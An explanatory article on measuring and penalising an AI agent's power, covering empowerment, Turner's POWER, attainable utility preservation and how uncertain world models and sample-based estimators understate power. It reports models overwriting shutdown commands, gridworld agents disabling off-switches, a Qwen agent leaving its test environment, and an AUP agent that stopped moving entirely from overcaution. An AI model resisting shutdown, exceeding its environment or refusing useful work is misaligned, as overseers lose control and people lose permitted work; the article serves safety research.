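# Pessimistic and uncertainty-aware estimation of an AI agent's power

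## How an agent's power is measured and penalised

In AI safety research, an agent's power is how much it could bring about from its present situation, over a range of goals or outcomes. A cleaning robot with a master key has more power than one locked in a cupboard, even if it never uses the key. A powerful agent can do more damage if its objective is wrong, so some researchers have proposed subtracting a penalty for power from the reward used to train the agent. The size of the penalty depends on an estimate of the agent's power, which is based on incomplete knowledge of the world. If the estimate is too low, the penalty is too small and the agent takes actions that the penalty was meant to deter. Pessimistic methods therefore set the estimate toward the high end of what the evidence allows.

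### States, rewards and world models

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step. At each step the world is in some state, such as a robot's position and the condition of everything in the room. The agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns numbers to states, or to actions taken in them. Designers choose this function to express the task. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value.

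A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal value V*_R(s) is the largest expected total discounted reward that any policy could collect from state s. The Q-value Q_R(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. Both depend on the transition function. Outside toy problems, an agent does not have this function, so it predicts outcomes with a world model, which is a description of how the world responds to its actions.

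Optimal value measures how well an agent could do at one goal from its current state, and power extends this measure to many goals.

### Why charge for power at all

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give a simple reason to penalise an agent's power as well as the damage it does. They would rather a cleaning robot did not carry a full bucket of water into a room of delicate electronic equipment, even if it has no plan to pour the water out. A penalty on damage would not apply when the robot enters, because nothing has been damaged yet, but a single mistake could now cause a great deal of damage.

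Agents might also seek power without being asked to, since most goals are easier to reach with more resources and a disabled off-switch. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of it. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, and the larger one contains a copy of everything in the smaller one plus something more. Any reward function can be varied by shuffling which states receive which rewards. Under certain conditions on how the branches connect, at least as many of the shuffled versions make the larger branch optimal as make the smaller one optimal. Shutdown is usually a state with no exit, which makes it about the smallest possible branch, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid it.

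Philosophers dispute how much this supports the larger worry that AI agents will disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that avoiding shutdown is far less than seizing control from everyone else. He also doubts that shuffled reward functions reveal much about the reward function an agent really has, since a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference merely by luck. Third, he argues that if the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the theorem implies that agents will tend to prefer Dreamland. Either the danger is therefore easy to fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

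Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without some knowledge of its goals. He argues that the claim is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. A penalty on power can be useful whichever side is right, because the bucket is a hazard even if the robot carrying it has no interest in power.

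Experimenters often look for power-seeking in behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which models working through maths problems received an instruction to shut down, and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. Such a test records what a system did, but penalising an agent's power requires a numerical measure of what it could do, and there are several ways to define one.

### Empowerment

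Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, borrowing from information theory. The idea is to treat the agent's actions as messages sent into the world and its later sensor readings as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel: the most information, in bits, that the agent could reliably get through it. In the form given by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, it is

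$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is the later sensor state, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) over the actions, so the result measures the agent's potential influence rather than how the agent actually behaves.

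In a world without chance, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. On open floor it can reach five cells in a single step, which is about 2.3 bits. At a dead end it can reach only two, which is 1 bit. Noise lowers the figure because different actions start to produce the same outcomes, so the sensor reading no longer shows which action the agent took. Salge and colleagues also note that an agent calculating its own empowerment relies on its world model, so faults in the model carry over into the result.

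Researchers have mostly used empowerment as something to maximise. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it but saw that the raw measure is a poor guide to impact. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for at most one bit, because the agent can only press it or not press it. Conversely, a bystander who writes down everything the agent does gives it maximal empowerment, even though the agent has hardly any impact. Penalising empowerment can also create perverse incentives. For example, an agent could reduce its penalty by smashing a vase, since it would then no longer have the option of smashing it.

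### Turner's POWER

Turner and colleagues start from goals rather than channels. They draw reward functions at random from some distribution D, ask how well the agent could do at each from state s, and average:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front rescales the discounted sum to something like an average per step, which keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1.

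Suppose every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a terminal state receives that state's reward, so its POWER is the average draw, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its POWER is the expected maximum of two draws, 2/3. If it can occupy the second state only on alternate steps, its POWER is about 0.59 for γ = 0.9. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4.

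Measured POWER depends on the distribution D. If D contains only reward functions that reward being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. POWER also depends on what the agent knows how to do. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five possible end states, two of which can be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With the uniform rewards above, an agent acting at random scores 1/2, one that has found the three easy end states scores 3/4, and one that knows all five scores 5/6, though the environment is the same in each case. Anyone penalising power has to decide whether to count what the agent can do now or what it could do after learning more.

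POWER avoids some problems with empowerment, such as the need to pick an arbitrary number of steps to look ahead. The two measures can also disagree badly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a relative of POWER, built from the probability that a person would attain each goal on a list. It proves that the ability to attain goals sets a lower bound on empowerment, but that empowerment sets no such bound on the ability to attain goals, because an interface can offer unlimited capacity over details that matter to no goal. In the paper's simulations, the two scores correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The paper studies human power, but the mathematics does not depend on whose power is measured, so a penalty on an AI agent's empowerment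 would also penalise a good deal of harmless control over irrelevant details.

Neither measure by itself accounts for the number of houses affected. With independent uniform rewards, an agent whose only choice is whether to press the button has a POWER of 2/3, whether the button blacks out a million houses or switches a bedside lamp. The measures reflect the difference only if the designers choose reward functions for which a blackout matters.

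### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty out of the same material. "Attainable utility" is their name for optimal value, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) charges the agent for changing it. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, stand-in reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, used to test how much the agent could achieve. They also choose a baseline action, written ∅, which here means doing nothing. The agent then trains on

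$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The subtracted term is the power penalty. The denominator makes it insensitive to the overall size of the auxiliary rewards, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of estimated power. Suppose doing nothing leaves two auxiliary goals worth 10 each, and some action makes them worth 12 and 8. The absolute changes add up to 4 and the scale is 20, so the penalty is 0.2λ. An average like POWER would show no change because the gain and loss cancel out, but AUP penalises a shift in either direction.

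Although the method is meant to preserve an agent's abilities, it penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an off-switch. If an agent is about to be shut down, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would leave that action unpenalised.

They tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny rooms on a square grid, each with one thing for the agent to avoid:

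- pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner
- bumping into a pacing person
- disabling the off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to cancel the measured change
- blocking a pallet already on its way to someone

With 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67, the AUP agent achieved the best outcome in all five. An ordinary reward-maximising agent failed the first three. A variant that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch, as expected from the argument above.

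So did a simpler version that learned without a world model and compared actions only one step ahead. If a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1−γ), and waiting one step before disabling it is worth γ/(1−γ). The difference is exactly 1, while the gap between staying on for good and going off is 1/(1−γ), or 250 at the experiment's γ of 0.996. The full version looked nine steps ahead, far enough for the comparison to include the shutdown.

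Only one of the five rooms, the one with the off-switch, is directly about an agent gaining power. The other four concern side effects and perverse incentives. The agents that planned ahead had perfect models of their gridworlds, so these experiments provide no evidence about what happens when the world model is uncertain.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of possible states. They averaged the changes over the auxiliary goals and dropped the scaling term. In the main runs they used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from frames of random exploration. They compared the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. They scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of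 green cells that the task reward ignored.

| SafeLife task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Removing cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results about side effects, but none of them is a measurement of power. Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, which puzzled the experimenters because the gridworlds had led them to expect the reverse. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and raising λ further made the agent stop moving entirely. That is an extreme case of overcaution, the loss of useful actions that would have been safe.

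Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), brings together AUP and POWER and acknowledges that it contains no method that reliably stops agents from seeking power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that AUP takes the agent's perspective and does not measure what humans can still do. That paper and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) belong to a separate line of work that aims to make AI systems protect or increase human power.

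### Doubt about the world, and which way caution points

Every formula above takes a world model as given. Model uncertainty is doubt about which world model is true, and data can reduce it, unlike chance within a known world. For example, a robot may know that a door's erratic lock opens on half of all tries. Each push is then a matter of chance, and further pushes teach the robot nothing about the lock. If the door is instead either always locked or never locked, and the robot has no idea which, it faces model uncertainty. Its chance of getting through on the first push is still one half, but that push shows which kind of door it is.

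Optimal values, Q-values and channel capacity all account for chance by averaging over the random outcomes that one world model predicts, but they don't account for uncertainty about the model itself. Each measure gives a different number under a different world model, so an agent with several plausible models has several estimates of its own power and needs a way to act on them.

Suppose an agent scores an action as estimated reward minus λ times estimated power. The action looks better than it is if the agent overestimates the reward or underestimates the power. Caution therefore calls for a low estimate of reward and a high, or pessimistic, estimate of power. Costs and harms also count against an action, so caution calls for high estimates of them too.

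That matters for reading the evidence, because most experiments on pessimism concern reward, cost or harm. Reversing the sign is easy, but the results may not carry over to power. An agent that incurs a cost can usually observe it and correct its estimate, whereas power depends on the best the agent could do at many goals it is not pursuing, and no sensor measures that. Without direct tests, it is at best plausible that a result about cost also holds for power.

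### An example with three world models

In a simple example, a software agent can do a job by running a familiar script for a reward of 5 or by using an unfamiliar tool for a reward of 8. The rewards are certain, but the agent is unsure what access the tool would give it. Three world models are consistent with its data. In model A the tool is harmless, in B it gives access to a little more of the system, and in C it gives the equivalent of administrator rights. Power is measured in arbitrary units, and doing nothing leaves it at 1 in every model.

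| World model | Probability | Power after doing nothing | Power after the familiar action | Power after the unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 10 |

Let λ be 1, and let the penalty apply only to power above 1. One way to estimate power is to average over the three models, weighting each by its probability. The familiar action has an average power of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 1.09, so its penalty is 0.09 and its score is 4.91. The unfamiliar action has an average power of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2, so its penalty is 1.2 and its score is 6.8. With this estimate, the agent uses the unfamiliar tool because it has the higher score.

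If A or B is the true world, the unfamiliar action is the right choice by the agent's own scoring, with 8 against 5 in A and 7 against 4.8 in B. In C it scores −1 and the familiar action scores 4.7. World C contributes 0.9 of the average penalty of 1.2, so the decision depends largely on the 0.1 probability assigned to C, the world that the agent has least reason to know well. Averaging would favour the familiar action only if enough probability moved from A to C to raise C to about 0.32. Below that level, the agent accepts a chance of ending up with ten times the power in exchange for three more units of reward.

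## Why ordinary estimates often understate power

The software agent in the last example calculated its power in each of three world models and then averaged the results. It is often easier to blend the models into one first, giving each outcome its average probability, and then calculate power once. The blend is a reasonable guide to what will happen on the next step, but it can be a poor guide to power, because in the blend, what the agent doesn't yet know becomes something it can't control.

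### Two buttons and a vault

Suppose an agent faces two buttons and a locked vault. In one world model, button 1 opens the vault and button 2 does nothing. In the other, button 2 opens it and button 1 does nothing. The agent's evidence favours neither model, so each has probability 1/2.

In either model, the choice of button determines whether the vault opens. The agent can therefore produce two distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment, the most information its actions can carry into its later sensor readings, is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The blended model predicts that each button opens the vault half of the time, so the sensor reading carries no information about which button the agent pressed, and empowerment is 0 bits. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, describe the simplest case, in which empowerment is zero because every action leads to the same next state.

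Turner's POWER, which averages how well the agent could do over many reward functions, also falls. Suppose the agent can press one button once, after which the vault stays open or shut permanently, and each of these two end states has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that knows which button works can pick the better end state, so its POWER is 2/3. In the blended model, either button leads to each end state with probability 1/2, so the agent's POWER is 1/2, the same as if it had no choice.

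An agent that walks up to the buttons therefore gains 1 bit of empowerment in every world it considers possible. Its empowerment does not increase under the blended model, so a penalty based on that model would let it approach the vault unpenalized.

### How much averaging can hide

The same thing happens with any number of models. Let W_i be the channel in model i, meaning the probability of each outcome given each action or sequence of actions, let p_i be the probability of that model, and let C be channel capacity. Then

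$$C\Big(\sum_i p_i W_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\, C(W_i)$$

The left side is the empowerment of the average model, and the right side is the average empowerment. For any fixed probability distribution Q over the agent's actions, an observer inferring the action from the outcome does at least as well if they also know which model is true, since they could ignore that knowledge. So the information the outcome gives about the action under the average model is at most the average of the information it gives under each model. In mathematical terms, mutual information is convex in the channel from actions to outcomes. The information under each model is at most that model's channel capacity, which is its empowerment, so choosing the best Q for the average model gives the inequality.

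Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) likewise argue in *Keep Your Options Open* that taking into account any context an agent can observe never lowers average empowerment. In the vault example, the context is which button works.

A proof in *Universal communication part II* (Lomnitz and Feder, 2012), which studies communication over unknown channels, shows that part of the loss is limited. For any fixed Q, blending loses at most the entropy of the probabilities p_i. This entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the agent is about which model is true. Two equally likely models have an entropy of 1 bit, so the vault example, which loses exactly 1 bit, reaches the limit.

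The total loss can be larger, because an agent that knew the true model might use different actions in each model. Suppose an agent can flip one switch on either of two control panels, each with 1,024 switches. In one model only the left panel is connected, and in the other only the right panel is. Each working switch has its own visible effect, so in either model the agent has 1,025 distinguishable outcomes, counting "nothing happens", which is about 10 bits. In the blend, every switch works half of the time, and capacity drops to half of log₂ 2,048, or 5.5 bits. Blending therefore hides about 4.5 bits of the agent's power, even though the agent is unsure about only one yes-or-no question, and it would hide more if the panels were bigger.

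For POWER, the inequality concerns values instead of channels. Let V^π_{R,i} be the value of policy π under reward function R in model i. Then

$$\max_\pi \sum_i p_i V^{\pi}_{R,i} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i \max_\pi V^{\pi}_{R,i}$$

In the inequality max E[V] ≤ E[max V], the left side is the agent's expected value if it commits to one policy before finding out which model is true, and the right side is its expected value if it finds out first. Any single policy does at most as well in each model as the best policy for that model, so its average can't exceed the right side. This is true for every reward function, so the inequality also holds for POWER. Decision analysts call the gap between the two sides the expected value of perfect information, which *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) defines as the expected payoff of deciding with the facts minus the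 expected payoff of deciding without them.

Both inequalities are proven results about power itself, not cost or reward. But they apply only when the agent averages over complete outcomes or complete policies. An agent that averages its models separately at every step can also overstate its power. Suppose the agent must pass through two doors to reach a room. In one model the first door is permanently locked, and in the other the second door is, so the agent can't reach the room in either. If the agent averages the two models at each step, it predicts that each door opens on half of all tries, and that it will almost certainly get through both if it keeps trying.

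### Agents that can learn

A real agent is usually between the two sides of these inequalities, because it doesn't know at the start which model is true but can find out.

Suppose the vault locks itself again after each press, and the agent has ten presses. If it knows which button works, each press carries 1 bit, for a total of 10. If it blends the models again at each press, the total is 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that allows for learning, because each action may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. Under this definition, the first press carries 0 bits because the agent can't control its outcome. But that outcome shows which button works, so the other nine presses carry 1 bit each. The learning agent therefore has 9 bits of empowerment, much closer to the informed agent's 10 than to the blended estimate of 0.

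*Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) gives similar bounds on the value of a learning agent. The lower bound is the value of the fixed policy that would be best in the average model, and the upper bound is the average of the best values in each separate model. A learning policy can do far better than a fixed one. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) gives the example of a binary tree in which one leaf, at an unknown position, holds a reward of 1. A tree ten levels deep has 1,024 leaves, so the best policy without memory has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the right one. A policy with memory can rule out each empty leaf, return to the root and try another, so it always collects the reward eventually. The example is about unknown rewards, but searching for the one password that unlocks a system has the same structure.

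The discount rate γ affects how much of this a power estimate captures. Suppose each trip down the tree takes ten steps and returning to the root takes no time. With γ = 0.999, the learning policy is worth about 100 times as much as the one without memory. With γ = 0.9, it is worth only about 1.5 times as much, because most successful searches finish too late to add much value. A designer who measures power with a low γ will therefore miss most of what an agent could do after a long search.

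### Estimates from samples

Even when the correct world model is known, researchers can calculate empowerment exactly only in small worlds. In larger ones, they estimate mutual information from samples of actions and their outcomes, and the usual estimators also tend to underestimate it.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, explain the common approach, known as a variational lower bound. It trains a neural network q to guess the agent's action from the outcome. If ω is the distribution from which the agent draws its actions, then

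$$I(A;O \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(A \mid O,s)}{\omega(A \mid s)}\right] + \text{(error of } q\text{)}$$

The error term measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the correct ones. Nobody can calculate it without knowing the correct probabilities, so the method leaves it out. Because the term is never negative, the resulting estimate is at most the true mutual information.

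Suppose an agent chooses between two equally likely actions, and each always leads to a different outcome. The mutual information between action and outcome is 1 bit. A network that assigns the correct action 90 per cent probability gives an estimate of log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. An untrained network that assigns each action 50 per cent probability gives an estimate of 0. The agent's influence is the same in both cases, but the estimate depends on how well the network has learned to detect it. Estimating empowerment also requires a search for the best distribution of actions, and if the search stops at a worse one, the estimate falls further.

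Zhao and colleagues report that these bounds need a lot of data, are often unstable in training and may be biased. They found that estimates based on the bounds matched the true pattern of empowerment in simple systems but not in more complicated ones. Their alternative trains a network to convert observations and actions into a form in which actions affect outcomes linearly, with Gaussian noise, which makes capacity easy to calculate. The result is no longer a lower bound, so it could be too high or too low where the linear form fits badly.

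### Measuring the influence of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) extends this kind of estimate to agents that read and write text. Its method, EELMA, needs only records of what an agent observed and did. It estimates how much the agent's current action reveals about a state some random number of steps later, averaged over the states the agent visits.

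EELMA first converts each piece of text into a short list of numbers, so that descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then trains networks to take the present observation and pick out one that came later in the same run from among others taken from different runs. The networks do this once with the agent's action as an added input and once without it. If the action makes the real future much easier to pick out, it probably had a large influence on that future. The estimate is the average difference between the networks' scores with and without the action.

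Song and colleagues tested the method on two games small enough to calculate the true values from counts of what happened. One was a five-by-five grid with boxes, played by GPT-4o-mini, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks, played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rank correlation between EELMA's state-by-state estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94.

A rank correlation shows that the estimates put states in nearly the right order, but a penalty also depends on how large the estimates are. The average estimate was too high for the grid (0.149 bits against a true value of 0.134) and about a quarter too low for the Tower of Hanoi (0.223 against 0.295). When another language model reworded the game descriptions, the grid estimate hardly changed, but the Tower of Hanoi estimate fell to 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the true value. So although EELMA trains its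 networks on lower bounds, the difference between their scores isn't a bound in either direction.

EELMA measures the influence an agent exerts under its current policy, not the most it could exert, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to penalise power. An agent that has a master key but never uses it would score low. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, EELMA's estimate for the grid game fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, because the agent made poorer use of the same grid and available moves. When they added boxes to the grid and disks to the puzzle, the agents' measured influence dropped relative to the maximum possible.

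EELMA does detect new access once an agent uses it. In one test, an agent had to find an administrator's username and password on a hidden page of a website and log in. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure is partly estimation error, but the gap between the two was clear. Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA to flag such moments, but they didn't test using it to set a penalty during training.

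Some high scores are harder to interpret. In a simulated customer-service job, smaller models issued many invalid commands and got back many different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence. In another test, a Qwen model that was supposed to use a copy of Reddit went to outside websites in about 40 per cent of its runs, and its score rose. Song and colleagues treat this increase as artificial because it didn't help with the task, but someone concerned about power might disagree, since an agent that leaves its test environment has more within reach. EELMA also leaves out influence through other people, such as changing what they believe or decide.

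### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

Better networks would improve these estimates, but there is a limit to how much power any method can guarantee from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a number which, with at least 99 per cent probability, is no higher than the true mutual information. The guarantee has to hold whatever distribution the samples come from. They prove that if N is at least 50, such a method will return at most

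$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with at least 96 per cent probability, even if the true figure is far higher. A nat is about 1.44 bits. With a million samples the limit is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The proof constructs a substitute distribution that keeps roughly the N² most common values of the true one and replaces the rarer values with a similar number of equally likely ones. Because the substitute has a limited number of possible values, its entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information can't be larger than entropy. A sample of size N from either distribution is unlikely to contain any of the rare values twice, so the pattern of repeats gives almost no way to tell the two apart. A method whose guarantee covers the substitute must return a low number for it, so it must also return a low number for the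 true distribution.

In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) give a related limit of ln N for estimates that compare samples from two distributions. They also argue that systems trained to maximise such bounds often learn only a few of the factors that matter, because a few are enough to reach the limit. An estimate of an agent's power could plausibly reach its limit in the same way after detecting only a few of the agent's options, but these papers don't include a test of that.

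McAllester and Stratos also compared several estimators on artificial data with known answers, using 128 samples at each training step. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) uses the same kind of matching task as EELMA. MINE and Donsker–Varadhan are also based on lower bounds. All figures are in nats.

| True mutual information | CPC | MINE | Donsker–Varadhan | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
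| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 2.72 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 10.27 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 61.96 | 104.18 |

CPC's estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates in its matching task, which here is ln 128, or 4.85. The last column shows McAllester and Stratos's own method, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another. It was by far the most accurate, but its estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound or an upper bound.

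The theorem matters less for small amounts of influence. EELMA's estimates were mostly below 1 bit, so its errors must have other causes. It also matters less if designers know something about the world in advance. If they know that each of 100 switches controls its own lamp, they can confirm 100 bits of influence with a few tests per switch. The theorem is about mutual information for the actions in the sample, so it limits empowerment estimates that rely on that kind of lower bound, but not every way of showing that an agent is powerful.

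### Why upper bounds are harder to use

A pessimistic estimate needs a number that power is unlikely to exceed, but these estimators give one that power is unlikely to fall below. Empowerment has a simple upper bound. An agent that takes T actions, each from a set A, can't send more information than it takes to write those actions down, so its empowerment is at most T log₂|A| bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state this bound for their version of the measure.

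An upper limit on power based only on the number of possible outputs is always correct but almost useless. For a language model that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, this limit is about 16,600 bits, whether the model is writing into an empty text file or an administrator's command line. A penalty that compares an action with doing nothing would subtract one limit from the other and get zero, so the most pessimistic estimate would produce no penalty.

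A tighter upper bound has to use evidence about the particular situation. McAllester and Stratos show that samples can support a useful upper bound on entropy, provided no single outcome adds too much to the estimate. The entropy of the outcomes is itself an upper bound on the information that the agent's actions carry. But this bound counts random noise in the world as if the agent had caused it, and it covers only the kinds of action the agent took while the data were collected.

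Another option is to sample world models according to their probabilities and calculate the agent's best value in each. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* notes that this only approximates the upper bound on a learning agent's value, and only with some probability. In the previous section's example, the unfamiliar tool gave the software agent a power of 10 in model C, which had a probability of 0.1. Ten sampled models would miss C about 35 per cent of the time. The agent would then estimate the tool's average power at around 1.3 instead of 2.2, with no sign that anything was missing.

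More samples would solve that problem, as long as model C is on the list. Data about the actions an agent has tried can't rule out a powerful action it hasn't tried. If nobody has typed the right password, the records look the same whether or not a password exists. An upper bound on power therefore has to rest partly on assumptions about unobserved actions.

### When learned values come out too high

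Ordinary estimates can also be too high. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns Q-values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. If the estimates contain random errors, that next action is often one whose value the algorithm has overestimated.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages almost 1. The errors also build up, because each state's estimate is used to calculate the estimates for the states that lead to it. If every state has two actions with errors like these and the discount factor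 γ is 0.9, the estimated values can settle around 5 when the true values are 0.

The earlier inequality, that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, also applies here. In the vault example, the higher number fairly describes an informed agent, because that agent could choose the better button in each world. The higher number in Q-learning comes from noise and doesn't reflect any extra option available to the agent.

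In attainable utility preservation, upward errors in the auxiliary Q-values could make an agent seem more powerful than it is, but a designer can't rely on them for pessimism because errors can also inflate the value of doing nothing. Suppose an action raises the true value of an auxiliary goal from 8 to 10. If the estimate for doing nothing is 2 too high, the difference disappears and so does the penalty. Q-learning also provides no basis for valuing outcomes the agent has never encountered. If its estimates start at zero and the agent has never seen the vault open, the estimated value of a goal that requires an open vault stays at zero, however many buttons the agent has left to try.

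## Upper confidence bounds on power

An upper confidence bound is a number that the true quantity exceeds only with some small probability δ. When there is little data, the bound stays close to the largest possible value, which is the opposite of starting every estimate at zero.

### A margin that shrinks with data

The simplest upper confidence bound is an estimate plus a margin. Suppose a robot has pushed a door n times, each push is an independent trial, and the door opened in a fraction p̂ of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the door's true chance of opening is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

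$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.12 after 100 pushes, 0.06 after 400 and 0.012 after 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as much data. After a single push the margin is larger than 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

An agent has to estimate many probabilities, and all the bounds need to hold simultaneously. The usual solution is to divide δ among them. This widens the margins surprisingly little because δ appears inside a logarithm. With a million bounds instead of one, each margin is only about 2.4 times as wide.

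The software agent choosing between a familiar script and an unfamiliar tool has three world models instead of a count of trials. It can still add a margin for uncertainty by estimating power as the mean across the models plus k standard deviations. The script's power has a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.11, while the tool's has a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 2.64, so the pessimistic estimate for the tool is 2.2 + 2.64k. After the penalty, the script scores 4.91 − 0.11k and the tool scores 6.8 − 2.64k. The agent switches to the script once k exceeds about 0.75.

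At that point the estimate for the tool is 4.2, less than half of the 10 it would have in model C. The estimate doesn't reach 10 until k is about 3, and for every smaller k the chance that the true power exceeds the estimate is the same 10 per cent. So a modest k can change the agent's decision, but it doesn't correspond to any particular level of confidence.

### How small errors grow over a long horizon

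Power depends on long sequences of steps, so bounding it requires converting a margin on one probability into a margin on attainable value. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, provides this conversion. Take two world models with the same rewards, all between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest sum, at any step, of the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities. In its original form, the lemma says that the value of any policy differs between the two models by at most γε/(2(1−γ)²). The square appears because an error can happen at any step and affect all the rewards after it.

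Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this overcounts, because over a long horizon it can treat more than 100 per cent of the probability as misplaced. They prove a tighter bound:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

Both bounds hold for every policy and every reward function in this range, so they also hold for the best policy for each reward function and for the average over reward functions that defines POWER. The table shows the result for a model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step, so ε = 0.02.

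| Discount rate γ | Largest possible value | Original bound on the error | Tighter bound | Largest error in POWER, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 0.91 |

Lobel and Parr show that their bound can't be improved, using an example with two states. In the true environment, the agent can stay forever in a state that gives a reward of 1. In the mistaken model, it has a small chance at each step of slipping into a state that gives 0 and has no exit. An agent with that model would badly underestimate how long it could keep what it has. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from training models differently, since better analysis of the same error won't help.

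This makes γ hard to choose. A low γ hides the results of long searches, as in the tree example, but a high γ makes the power estimate very sensitive to small errors in the model.

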